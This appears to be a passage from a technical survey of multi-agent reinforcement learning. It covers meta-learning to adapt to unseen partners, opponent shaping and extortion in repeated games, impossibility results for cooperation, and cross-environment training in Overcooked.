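The same training teaches an agent to adapt to partners if each task is a different partner. *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2021) tested this in two small games. In the first, two players each choose one of five levers, and both score a point if they choose the same one. A player must use all five levers before repeating any. Each scripted partner repeats one fixed order, so there are 120 possible partners. The agent trained with 60 and was tested with the other 60. In the second game, a speaker sees which of five landmarks holds the reward and sends one of five signals to a listener, who picks a landmark. Each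 partner has its own code for matching signals to landmarks.

An episode lasts 50 steps, so in the lever game an agent that knew its partner's order in advance would score 50, and a random one would score about 10. The agent does not see which lever its partner pulls, so its only clue is the reward. A network that received its last action and last reward averaged 35.03 with unfamiliar partners in the lever game and 34.94 in the signalling game. Networks that did not receive the reward scored below 10 in both.

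Charakorn and colleagues then paired these agents with others that had also learned, including pairs of "independent learners" that had simply trained together.

| Pairing | Lever game | Signalling game |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners, same training run | 48.75 | 38.80 |
| Independent learners, different runs | 13.80 | 10.42 |
| Memory agent with its own copy | 49.28 | 30.26 |
| Memory agents, different runs | 30.02 | 30.84 |
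| Memory agent with an independent learner | 32.62 | 25.63 |

The independent learners had the same kind of network, including memory, but had trained with only one partner, and they did little better than chance with a stranger. The memory agents' scores fell much less. They still scored 19 points more with a copy of themselves than with a stranger in the lever game, so some of what they had learned was a convention that strangers did not share.

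With the total amount of training fixed, agents scored higher with strangers as the number of training partners rose from 15 to 30, 45 and 60. When Charakorn and colleagues kept the number at 60 but chose partners that resembled each other, training scores held up but test scores fell sharply. The agents also coped with episodes of 500 steps, ten times as long as in training, and with partners who changed midway. In the signalling game, though, they adapted more slowly to the second partner than to the first. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that the network treats an empty hidden state as the sign of a new partner, and the state is not cleared when the partner changes mid-episode.

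This early work covers easy cases, in which rewards arrive at every step and a held-out partner differs from the training partners only in its order or code. Most games have no such ready-made list of 120 partners.

RL² can also train agents on a distribution of games, as in *Self-Play Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), which Mali (2026) summarises in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Complex Game-Theoretic Scenarios*. Each game is a randomly drawn payoff table, either for a coordination game or a zero-sum game. The agents train by self-play, each learning separately with its own RL² network, and have to work out the game as they play it. Mali reports that they adapt from few samples and generalise across games, and describes the work as a theoretical proof of concept.

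Mali measures Nash regret, which is how much the players could gain if each switched alone to a best response. This suits the competitive games better than the coordination games. Two players who choose by coin toss in the door game have zero regret, because neither can gain by changing alone, yet they score only half the points. In self-play, each agent also adapts alongside a copy that is adapting in the same way, so low regret does not imply success with a stranger.

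Two papers from 2025 replace a standard procedure for computing equilibria with a learned network. *Meta-Learning in Self-Play Regret Minimization* trains on families of similar games, including situations from the last betting round of poker, and its learned procedures considerably outperform the standard ones on those games. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning* uses a recurrent network, which took about ten minutes to train on a single processor for one-shot games and ten hours for games played over several turns. This network stopped reaching equilibria on games from another distribution. In both papers the game's payoffs are known, which makes the task easier than discovering them by playing.

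The largest test of memory-based adaptation is DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, from 2023. DeepMind trained this transformer on a vast range of tasks with varying rules in a simulated three-dimensional world, and it adapts to held-out tasks about as fast as people do. Hoppmann and Scholz discuss two techniques that helped it scale: distillation, in which a new network first learns to imitate a trained one, and an automatic curriculum, which chooses the next training tasks. DeepMind also trained the agent on two-player cooperative tasks, but its co-players were copies of itself, so these tasks test adaptation to new rules more than to new partners.

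### Working out which partner it is

An agent that knows what kinds of partner exist can calculate how likely each one is. Suppose a door-game partner of type A goes left 90 per cent of the time and one of type B 20 per cent, and the two types are equally common. After the partner has gone left twice, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(A\mid \text{two lefts})=\frac{0.5\times0.9^2}{0.5\times0.9^2+0.5\times0.2^2}=\frac{0.81}{0.85}\approx0.95.$$

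The agent should now go left, and it can expect to match 87 per cent of the time.

Suppose the partner is neither type and chooses left or right by tossing a coin. One time in four it will start with two lefts, and the agent will be just as sure of type A. More evidence does not help, because each left multiplies the odds on A by 4.5 and each right divides them by 8. After five lefts and five rights the agent is 95 per cent sure of type B, and after ten of each it is 99.7 per cent sure.

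In the plain door game, this mistake doesn't lower the agent's score, because either door matches a coin-tosser half the time. It does lower the score if the agent can also stay out for a certain 0.6 points. The agent with 95 per cent confidence in A goes left because it expects 0.87 points, but it gets 0.5 on average.

Adding the coin-tosser as a third type, equally likely at the start, solves the problem in this example. After five lefts and five rights, the agent is 90 per cent sure that its partner is the coin-tosser. An agent without the third type can at least check whether the type it considers most likely, B, fits the partner's moves. A type B partner has only about a 3 per cent chance of going left five or more times in ten.

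A recurrent network trained only with partners of types A and B will make the same mistake with a coin-tosser, because it scores highest in training by acting as though it had done this calculation. Its belief is spread over the hidden state, which makes the check for a poor fit harder to run.

*On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination* (Zand, Parker-Holder and Roberts, 2022) applies this kind of inference to Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints, which mean little without a shared convention. The agent has a pool of seven trained or scripted policies and must work out which one its partner is using.

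The partner's action depends on the agent's own cards, which the agent cannot see, so the agent has to guess both its cards and the partner's policy. After each of the partner's moves, the agent draws a hand that would explain the move under its current guess about the policy, then draws a policy that would explain the move given that hand. This alternation is called Gibbs sampling. The agent then plays the policy it has drawn most often so far, assuming that a policy plays best with a copy of itself. It also removes from the pool any policy that would almost never have made the observed move. This speeds up the search, but it could remove the right policy if the partner makes one uncharacteristic mistake.

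The table gives averages over the seven partners, calculated from Zand and colleagues' results, each of which comes from 1,000 games. The last column is the score with a copy of the partner or, if the pool lacks the partner's policy, with the best remaining policy.

| Partner's policy | Average of the fixed policies | Chosen by inference | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the pool | 7.8 | 18.1 | 19.7 |
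| Left out of the pool | 5.8 | 11.6 | 15.6 |

When the pool contains the partner's policy, an agent that infers which policy its partner is using scores nearly as well within a single game as a copy of the partner would. When the pool does not contain it, the best remaining policy scores about four points lower, and the agent falls another four points short of that. After the agent had played four games with the same partner, reusing the policy that had worked, its average score rose to 14.4, which recovered most of the second loss.

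Most of these partners also resembled a policy that remained in the pool. Two of the seven policies came from the same algorithm with different random seeds, and the four scripted ones formed two similar pairs. Only Rainbow, a learned agent, had no close counterpart. With Rainbow as the partner, the method still scored 11.36, while a single policy trained with all seven partners, including Rainbow, scored 4.28. Zand and colleagues say the method will do badly if nothing in the pool is compatible with the partner.

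### Learning the hidden variable

Often nobody can list all the possible partners or tasks. Two methods from 2019 and 2020, PEARL and variBAD, train a network to compress recent experience into a short vector, $z$, that represents what is hidden about the task. The network outputs a probability distribution over $z$ that narrows as the agent gathers experience.

PEARL draws one value of $z$, plays a whole episode as if it were correct, and then updates the distribution. In variBAD, the policy receives the distribution itself at every step, so it can take its uncertainty into account. Suppose the ten rounds of the door game with rigid partners form one episode. A PEARL agent guesses a door and keeps to it for the first episode, scoring 10 or 0 with an average of 5, and scores 10 from the second episode on. A variBAD agent can switch after the first round, so it averages 9.5 in the first episode.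 PEARL's approach is simpler, but it can waste a whole episode, which matters more when episodes are long.

A partner's choices in the door game are always visible, so neither agent has to do anything special to learn about its partner. Suppose instead that an agent that stays out for 0.6 points doesn't see its partner's choice. Against a rigid partner of unknown type, playing the first round would earn 0.1 points less on average than staying out, but the agent would then score 1 in each of the other nine rounds. Over ten rounds it would average 9.5 points, against 6 for staying out every time. An agent learning by trial and error may never discover this, because playing the first round lowers its score immediately and the benefit comes later.

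*Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (Ma et al., 2024) introduces PACE, which encourages probing by rewarding the agent during training for how well it can identify its co-player from the history of play so far. The agent learns to seek out situations that reveal who its co-player is while it is unsure, and to play a best response once it is confident. In a small poker game, a version of Overcooked with a limited view and a predator–prey game, agents trained this way explored more actively and adapted faster than those trained with earlier methods.

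Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a hidden variable for a whole team that moves to a new task. Their method, MATE, has a recurrent encoder that turns a record of observations, actions and rewards into a distribution over $z$. A decoder then has to predict what happens next from the current observations, the actions and $z$. Training lowers

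$$\|\hat o_{t+1}-o_{t+1}\|^2+\|\hat r_t-r_t\|^2+\beta\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where the first two terms are the errors in the predicted observations and rewards. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises the encoder for moving far from a standard bell-shaped distribution. Since tasks differ in their transitions and rewards, $z$ can lower the prediction error only by carrying information about the task.

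In the independent version of MATE, each agent encodes only its own experience. The centralised version uses a single encoder for all agents' experience, so the agents cannot act separately. The mixed version gives each agent its own encoder and combines the encoders' outputs during training, with more weight on agents whose view is currently more informative.

MATE adapts through fine-tuning as well as memory. After training, Schäfer and colleagues froze the encoders and fine-tuned the policies on each new task for 5 to 50 million steps, which is far from few-shot. The comparison agents also had recurrent networks. Each score below is an average of the middle runs out of five, and every column uses the same number of steps on the new task.

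| Trained on, then moved to | From scratch | Fine-tuned, no $z$ | Centralised MATE | Mixed MATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box: 8×8 grid, then 12×12 | 0.69 | 1.24 | 2.07 | 2.32 |
| Pushing a box: 8×8 grid, then 20×20 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Warehouse: shelves on one side, then both | 0.04 | 7.06 | 3.45 | 7.34 |
| Warehouse: shelves on both sides, then one | 12.39 | 0.03 | 3.08 | 0.02 |
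| Warehouse, four robots: small, then corridor | 50.13 | 42.75 | 45.53 | 43.96 |

The hidden variable helped most in box-pushing, where both agents have to push together. In the fourth row, pre-training seriously hurt performance, and no version of MATE fixed this. Schäfer and colleagues think pre-trained agents sometimes explore less than new ones.

The third row shows that an encoder can distinguish a new layout even when the agents using it play that layout poorly. Schäfer and colleagues plotted the values of $z$ from a centralised encoder trained only on one-sided warehouses, and the values from the two-sided warehouse formed their own cluster. On that layout, agents with the centralised encoder still scored below agents without $z$, although results varied widely between runs.

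### Reading others by analogy with oneself

Most of these methods need many partners or tasks to train on. *MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, March 2026) tries to avoid this by having an agent learn about other agents from its own behaviour. It starts with a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions so that the agent can plan ahead. A second network learns to infer the goal and beliefs behind the agent's own actions. The agent already knows its own goal and beliefs, so it can check the inferences without outside labels. It also checks whether the inferred goal and beliefs would have produced the same actions.

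The agent then applies the second network to the others' actions to infer their goals and beliefs, and merges these into one summary for planning. In StarCraft battles with limited training time, Wang and colleagues report a win rate 54 per cent higher than that of earlier world models that run separately on each agent. Few-shot generalisation improved 2.4-fold over world models with central training. Other recent systems prompt a language model to write hypotheses about what the other players are doing.

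The analogy is safest when the others behave much as the agent would. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, different goals lead to distinguishable behaviour, but partners with the same goal can also behave differently. In the door game, every partner wants to match, so knowing a partner's goal does not tell the agent which door to take. The method would have to learn the partner's convention some other way.

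### Memory or gradient steps

Memory and gradient steps differ most in how quickly they let an agent adapt. An agent with memory can change its behaviour after a single step, as the copying agent does, and needs no gradient updates once it is in use. Gradient steps require several episodes of play first, which is usually too slow with a partner the agent will meet only once.

Gradient steps can still work from little data when the outer loop has chosen good training opponents. *L2E* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) adapts by taking three gradient steps, though it is often grouped with methods that model the opponent. Its new idea is to generate its own opponents. Some learn to beat the agent even after it has adapted, and others get a bonus for playing differently from earlier ones. The results are average winnings in Leduc poker, a game with a very small deck.

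| Opponent | L2E | MAML | Explicit opponent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays at random | 0.42 | 1.27 | 0.30 |
| Always calls | 1.34 | −0.23 | −0.01 |
| Plays by the strength of its hand | 0.38 | −1.42 | −0.13 |
| Near a Nash equilibrium | −0.03 | −0.77 | −0.36 |
| Sees all the cards | −1.15 | −2.93 | −1.82 |

The MAML agent in this comparison also took three gradient steps, but it had trained on random or hand-written opponents. It did best only against the random player, so the training opponents account for much of the gap between it and L2E. The explicit-model agent, which fits a model of the opponent to a little data and then trains against it, did worse than L2E throughout. Wu and colleagues did not include an RL²-style agent, so their results do not show whether adapting by gradient steps or from memory is better.

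Long histories are harder for memory-based methods to use. A recurrent network must compress the whole history into a hidden state of fixed size, and a transformer loses whatever falls outside its context window. Gradient-based adaptation can draw on any number of episodes, but only if the designer allows more gradient steps. The meta-learned sumo robots, limited to three steps, gained nothing from longer rounds.

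In environments outside the training family, a memory-based agent can only use the habits it has learned. When the payoffs are reversed, the copying agent keeps copying, however long it plays with its partner. The memoryless agent that starts with an even chance of choosing either door does better. The slope of its score changes sign when the payoffs reverse, so one exact gradient step moves it to the door that now scores, and it scores in every later round. In practice, it would have to estimate that slope from play.

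Memory is the better choice when time is short and the new partner or game probably resembles those seen in training. If the agent will stay in the new setting for a long time, it makes sense to start with memory and continue training when the score stops improving. A designer can also build both into one agent from the start, as Al-Shedivat and colleagues did with recurrent sumo robots that also took meta-learned gradient steps.

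## Adapting to co-players that are also learning

The copying agent averages 9.5 out of 10 in the door game because its partner never changes door. When two copying agents meet and each picks its first door at random, half the time they match and keep matching. The rest of the time they pick different doors, so each copies the other's last choice, and they swap doors every round and finish with 0. Their average is 5, no better than that of two rigid agents from different training runs. Two agents that switch doors after every miss fail in the same way.

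A little randomness fixes this. Suppose each agent keeps its door after a match and switches with probability one half after a miss. After a miss, the two match in the next round if exactly one switches, which happens half the time. They miss about once in ten rounds on average. Any other shared switching probability $p$ does worse, because the chance that exactly one agent switches, $2p(1-p)$, is highest at one half.

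| Pairing | Average over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Copier with a rigid partner | 9.5 |
| Copier with a copier | 5 |
| Random switcher with a rigid partner | 9.0 |
| Random switcher with a copier | 9.0 |
| Random switcher with a random switcher | 9.0 |

An outer loop that samples only rigid partners will favour copying, which earns half a point more than random switching with those partners. If more than about one partner in nine is a copy of the agent, random switching earns more overall.

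### A gradient that counts the other agent's learning

Al-Shedivat and colleagues' sumo robots could not influence their prerecorded opponents. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2021) removes that restriction with Meta-MAPG. Two agents play some episodes, then each takes a policy-gradient step based on them, and this repeats several times. The outer loop chooses agent $i$'s starting parameters $\phi^i_0$ to raise its total return over the whole sequence. Both agents learn from the same episodes, so agent $i$'s starting policy affects the policies they both end up with.

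For the return after $\ell+1$ updates, the gradient is the average of

$$G^i(\tau_{\ell+1})\Big(\underbrace{\nabla\log\pi(\tau_0\mid\phi^i_0)}_{\text{current policy}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{\ell+1}\nabla\log\pi(\tau_k\mid\phi^i_k)}_{\text{own learning}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{\ell+1}\nabla\log\pi(\tau_k\mid\phi^{-i}_k)}_{\text{peer learning}}\Big).$$

Here $\tau_k$ is the trajectory after $k$ updates, $G^i$ is agent $i$'s return from it, and $\phi^i_k$ and $\phi^{-i}_k$ are the two agents' parameters after those updates. Each gradient is taken with respect to agent $i$'s initial parameters, $\phi^i_0$. The current-policy term is the ordinary policy gradient. The own-learning term accounts for how the initial parameters affect the agent's own later policies, as MAML does. The peer-learning term, which Al-Shedivat and colleagues' method lacks, accounts for how they affect the other agent's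 later policies.

In a game that Kim and colleagues use to test the peer-learning term, one agent picks a number $x$ and the other picks $y$. The first earns $xy$ and the second loses that amount. Suppose the second starts at $y=1$ and each takes one gradient step of size 0.5. The first agent moves to $x+0.5$ and the second to $1-0.5x$, so the first then earns $(x+0.5)(1-0.5x)$. This is highest, at 0.78, if the first agent starts at $x=0.75$. Without the peer-learning term, the outer loop treats $1-0.5x$ as a fixed number and keeps raising the starting $x$ until it reaches 2. The first agent then earns 0, less than the 0.5 it would earn by starting at $x=0$.

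Kim and colleagues also tested Meta-MAPG in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher reward in that round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agent met co-players it had not seen before, which started out mostly cooperating or mostly defecting and then learned by policy gradient. It cooperated at first, which encouraged the co-player to keep cooperating, and then defected to take advantage.

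With the peer-learning term, total reward was 13.77, against 6.13 without it. With co-players from a different distribution, the scores were 11.12 and 7.60, so the advantage shrank by more than half. The term made little difference when two agents controlled the front and back legs of one simulated robot and shared its reward. The teammate was already learning to raise that reward, so influencing its learning could add little.

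Meta-MAPG needs the co-players' parameters during meta-training, but not afterwards. Estimating them from the co-players' behaviour lowered the score, but the score stayed above that of the method without the peer term. Kim and colleagues also hoped to use the sumo robots, but could not reproduce the earlier results with the default reward settings.

### Shaping the other learner

Opponent shaping means influencing how another agent learns, even when that agent is not strictly an opponent. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced it with an algorithm called LOLA. A naive learner follows the gradient of its own return as though the other agent's policy were fixed. A LOLA agent tries to increase the return it will get after the other agent's next naive learning step, taking into account how its own policy affects that step.

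The LOLA paper uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector loses nothing and a lone cooperator loses 3. After training, two naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, which is almost constant defection. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly by learning tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

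LOLA looks only one learning step ahead, and it assumes that the other agent is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, avoid both problems by treating the whole learning process as a game of its own. In M-FOS, a move is the choice of a policy for the next episode, and the reward is the return from that episode. This larger game lasts for 100 of the other agent's updates, and the agent learns to play it well by trial and error. For the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, they report average reward per round.

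| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS | Naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner did worse against M-FOS than if it had defected in every round, which would have guaranteed it a score of at least −2. The result against LOLA is less solid. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisation methods and reported the better one for each pairing. With the other method, M-FOS and LOLA scored about the same, −1.03 and −1.02. Two M-FOS agents cooperated only because of their training schedule, which began with naive partners and gradually replaced them with M-FOS agents.

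Shaping that works in one game can fail badly in another. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each decides whether to swerve. In Lu and colleagues' version, a crash gives each driver a reward of −100. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 because each kept driving straight to make the other swerve.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether shaping carries over to a new game in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. Their outer loop learns a rule, called DUOS, for updating a policy. After each 20-round match, the rule uses the agent's own experience and payoffs to adjust the probability of each action in each situation. The agent trained against a mix of copies of itself, naive learners and fixed strategies. By the end of 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner facing DUOS cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds, while DUOS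 cooperated in 16.4 per cent. Two DUOS agents almost always cooperated with each other by the end, even when they came from different training runs.

Lee and colleagues then froze the rule they had trained on the prisoner's dilemma and tested it in Chicken and Stag Hunt. In Stag Hunt, two players do best by hunting together, but each can get a smaller payoff safely by acting alone. The rule came third of seven methods in Chicken and fifth of seven in Stag Hunt. In tournaments without one strong competitor, a rule trained on Chicken itself scored 2.11 per round and the transferred rule scored 1.81, while a rule trained on Stag Hunt scored 0.25 more than the transferred one. Lee and colleagues call this zero-shot because the rule is fixed, but the agent still starts from a random policy and learns over 50 matches of the new game. All these games have two players and two actions. In Coin Game,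 where two players collect coins on a small grid, even a rule trained on the game itself was ordinary policy gradient and showed no sign of shaping.

### From extortion to cooperation

M-FOS and similar methods divide agents into naive learners, which update often, and shapers, which observe those updates over many games. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that shaping naive learners is then an ordinary single-agent reinforcement-learning problem, in which one long episode covers many games. They also propose an explanation, starting with extortion, of why two shapers end up cooperating.

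Suppose we add 2 to every payoff in LOLA's version of the prisoner's dilemma, so that mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection 0, a lone defector 2 and a lone cooperator −1. A player cooperates with probability 0.8 if both cooperated in the last round, 0.3 if it alone cooperated, 0.5 if it alone defected, and 0 if both defected. In the long run, this extorter earns three times as much as its co-player, whatever the co-player does. The co-player's best response is to cooperate in every round, which earns it 0.43 per round while the extorter gets 1.29. Press and Dyson discovered such strategies in 2012.

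Extortion benefits a player only if the other player adapts to it. Two players that both extort end up defecting permanently and earn nothing. Either would then gain by cooperating more, so learning pushes both towards cooperation.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (February 2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that agents can learn to cooperate without a separate class of naive learners. Their agents are small recurrent networks that play 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs just given. An agent plays half of its episodes against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consists of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent isn't told which kind of co-player it has, so it has to infer this from the play.

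Agents were trained with two algorithms, A2C and Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). A2C is a standard method that does not account for other agents' learning. PPI trains a network to predict the actions, observations and rewards in a game. To choose an action, a PPI agent uses this network to simulate the next 15 rounds and favours actions that lead to higher reward. Across 10 training runs with different random seeds, agents trained with either algorithm came to cooperate with each other.

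Two changes to the training led to mutual defection instead. In one, Weis and colleagues told the agent at the start of each episode which fixed strategy it was facing, or that it was facing another learner. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies, so that agents trained only with another learner. For PPI, they also pre-trained the network on random play instead of games between fixed strategies, so this comparison changes two things at once.

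Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process in separate stages, using PPI. An agent trained only against the fixed strategies learned to find a best response to each within a single episode, without changing its weights. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. Finally, they trained two extorting agents against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within an episode, and the weight updates reinforced this until both cooperated. Adapting from memory within an episode makes the agents vulnerable to extortion, and they learn to extort others through slower changes to their weights.

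The last stage was less reliable with A2C. Over five runs, pairs of extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The A2C extorter earned about 1.25 per round against its frozen victim, more than the 1 from mutual cooperation, while the PPI extorter earned about 0.9.

The same ability that leads these agents to cooperate also makes them exploitable. An agent that adapts quickly but has fixed weights after training is in the same position as the frozen agent if its co-player keeps learning. This matters much less in games with a shared reward, because the co-player gains nothing by exploiting it. The evidence for cooperation comes from agents that had trained together, playing a single game with two players and two actions. Weis and colleagues expect the mechanism to extend to language models, which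 also adapt from context and train on varied data. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) shows language-model agents influencing each other's learning, again in repeated games with small payoff tables.

### Why no agent can adapt to every partner

A learning agent can fail to cooperate even with a partner that is always willing to. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved this for the door game with $N$ doors and no last round. The agent earns 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, and knows these rewards from the start. Loftin and Oliehoek measure its loss against the best single door it could have used from the beginning, allowing for how the partner would have reacted.

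Some partners are hopeless for an obvious reason, such as one that punishes a wrong first move forever. Loftin and Oliehoek exclude these by requiring the partner to be "open-ended". If the agent commits to one door for good, its long-run average must come out the same whatever happened before. The theorem states that for any $N\ge 3$, any learning algorithm and any small positive $\delta$, there is an open-ended partner that costs the agent at least

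$$\frac12\left(\frac{N-2}{N}-\delta\right)^2$$

per round. With a tiny $\delta$, this is about 0.06 for three doors and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches one half as the number of doors grows.

The proof uses a partner designed to exploit the agent's way of learning. Suppose the agent eventually settles on one door. The partner chooses at random until the agent has almost certainly settled. After that, it favours the door the agent was least likely to settle on. It goes there whenever the agent has just used that door, and otherwise chooses at random. The agent usually ends up at another door, where it matches only one time in $N$, and never discovers that it would have matched every time at the favoured door.

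Suppose instead that the agent never stops switching doors. The partner predicts how long the agent will stay at its current door, chooses at random for longer than that, and only then joins it. The partner makes these random periods long enough that, with high probability, the agent never outlasts one. The general bound is lower because it also covers agents that decide at random whether to settle or keep switching.

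With two doors the general bound is zero, but the argument about endless switching still works. The random switcher from the start of this section changes doors about every four rounds when its partner chooses at random. The kind of partner used in the argument would limit it to half the points, although staying at either door would eventually have earned it a point every round.

The theorem is about the worst case, in which the partner's designer knows the agent's algorithm and builds the partner to defeat it. Loftin and Oliehoek note that learning is possible if the partner is "flexible", meaning that a trial of some fixed length reliably shows how well a strategy will do, whatever happened earlier. An existing algorithm then does as well in the long run as the best of the strategies it chooses among. Partners that respond only to the agent's last few actions also allow such guarantees.

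Many ordinary learners are not flexible, however. Fictitious play, for example, responds to all of the other player's past moves. If an agent has gone left 1,000 times, a partner using fictitious play will not follow it to the right until it has gone right more than 1,000 times, so a short trial would make it look as if the partner will never follow.

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that the partner adapts rationally. The partner might use the simplest strategy that is a best response to its beliefs about the agent, or reason only a limited number of steps about what the agent expects. They did not prove that either assumption is enough. The partner in the general proof may be impossible to program when the agent randomises between settling and switching, so their paper left open whether a programmable agent could succeed with every programmable open-ended partner.

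Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, instead assume that each member of a population learns well enough that no single fixed action would have earned it much more, and that any two members do about as well together as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both. A newcomer can still fail, because the members may recognise each other by an arbitrary opening sequence of moves that the newcomer does not know.

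A newcomer can solve this problem using recordings of members playing together. It imitates a member for long enough to establish good joint play, then commits to a strategy that leaves its partner no reason to switch to anything worse. This takes far fewer recordings than learning to imitate a member for the whole game, which requires a number that grows exponentially with the game's length. The method depends on members being able to cooperate with each other. Loftin and colleagues prove that for some populations of individually competent learners without this property, even unlimited recordings are not enough.

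## Training on varied environments, varied partners, or both

Loftin and Oliehoek's impossibility proof relies on a partner designed to defeat one particular agent. The partners an agent meets in practice are more ordinary, and a designer can prepare the agent for them by varying its training partners, its training environments, or both. Researchers disagree about which matters more.

Most of their experiments use Overcooked. Two cooks in a small grid kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a plate and carry the soup to a serving hatch. The team earns 20 points per soup. Researchers usually use the same five kitchens. In one, Coordination Ring, the cooks can walk clockwise or anticlockwise around a central block. Counter Circuit is a larger loop where they can also pass onions across the counter in the middle.

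### Three training objectives

Let $S(\pi,\pi',m)$ be the expected total reward when policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ play together in environment $m$. Three methods train $\pi$ to raise three different averages:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Fictitious Co-Play:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\pi'\sim\mathcal{P}}\big[S(\pi,\pi',m_0)\big]\\
\text{CEC:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{M}}\big[S(\pi,\pi,m)\big]\\
\text{CECP:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{M},\;\pi'\sim\mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{M}}}\big[S(\pi,\pi',m)\big]
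\end{aligned}$$

Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent in one environment, $m_0$, with partners drawn from a population $\mathcal{P}$. Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC) trains the agent with a copy of itself in environments drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{M}$. Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP) varies both environments and partners, drawing the partners from a population $\mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{M}}$ that was trained across many environments.

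Strouse and colleagues introduced Fictitious Co-Play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and kept three versions of each: the untrained network, a version that scored about half as much as the finished agent, and the finished agent. They then trained a new agent with partners drawn from these 96 frozen versions. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) explains that the separate training runs give the partners different conventions and the earlier versions add different levels of skill.

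E3T, a 2023 method, trains without a population of partners. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) describes E3T's training partner as a mixture of a copy of the agent and a policy that acts at random. The agent also learns to predict the partner's next action from recent play. Like Fictitious Co-Play, E3T trains in one environment.

Suppose the rooms in the door game differ, but each has a left door and a right door. CEC pairs the agent with a copy of itself, so always going left succeeds in every room, and varying the rooms does not discourage it. Fictitious Co-Play favours copying the partner if its population includes some partners that always go left and others that always go right. CEC could still produce adaptable agents if no simple convention works in all the environments, or if reacting to the partner is easier to learn than such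 a convention, but experiments are needed to show whether either happens.

### Self-play across many kitchens

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho et al., 2025) first tests CEC in a small grid game called Dual Destination. Two agents start on opposite sides and must stand on different target cells. They earn 3 points for each step they do this, and lose 1 point every step. An agent that responds perfectly to its partner loses 3 points in the three steps it needs to reach a target, then nets 2 points in each of the remaining 97 steps, for a total of 191 out of a possible 200, or 0.955.

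Jha and colleagues paired separately trained CEC agents on a grid that the agents had not seen in training. The pairs scored 0.931, a shortfall of 4.8 points, which a pair would lose by arriving between one and two steps late. Agents trained by self-play on that one grid did badly with unfamiliar partners. Fictitious Co-Play did better with unfamiliar partners on that grid but failed when the starting positions and targets moved. CEC scored 0.966 on new grids.

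CEC also needed memory. In Dual Destination, an otherwise similar network without memory never reached a positive score. Both agents can see the whole grid, so the network did not need memory to find the targets. The network may have used memory to track its partner, as the memory-based agents described earlier do.

A harder version of the game has two pairs of targets, and the agents can use either pair, which gives four solutions instead of two. CEC's score on new grids fell from 0.966 to 0.446. On the fixed grid, CEC scored 0.404, still higher than the 0.251 of Fictitious Co-Play, which had trained on that grid. The large drop is consistent with CEC agents still settling on conventions, but the harder version may just take longer to learn.

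For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about $1.16\times10^{17}$ kitchens. It keeps only the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, then puts an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving hatch within a cook's reach, adds a second set on the remaining walls, and places the cooks. Half the time it also rotates the kitchen by 90 degrees. If the objects stand exactly where they do in a test kitchen, the program starts again. CEC had therefore trained on the floor plans of the five standard kitchens, but not with the objects arranged as they are in those kitchens.

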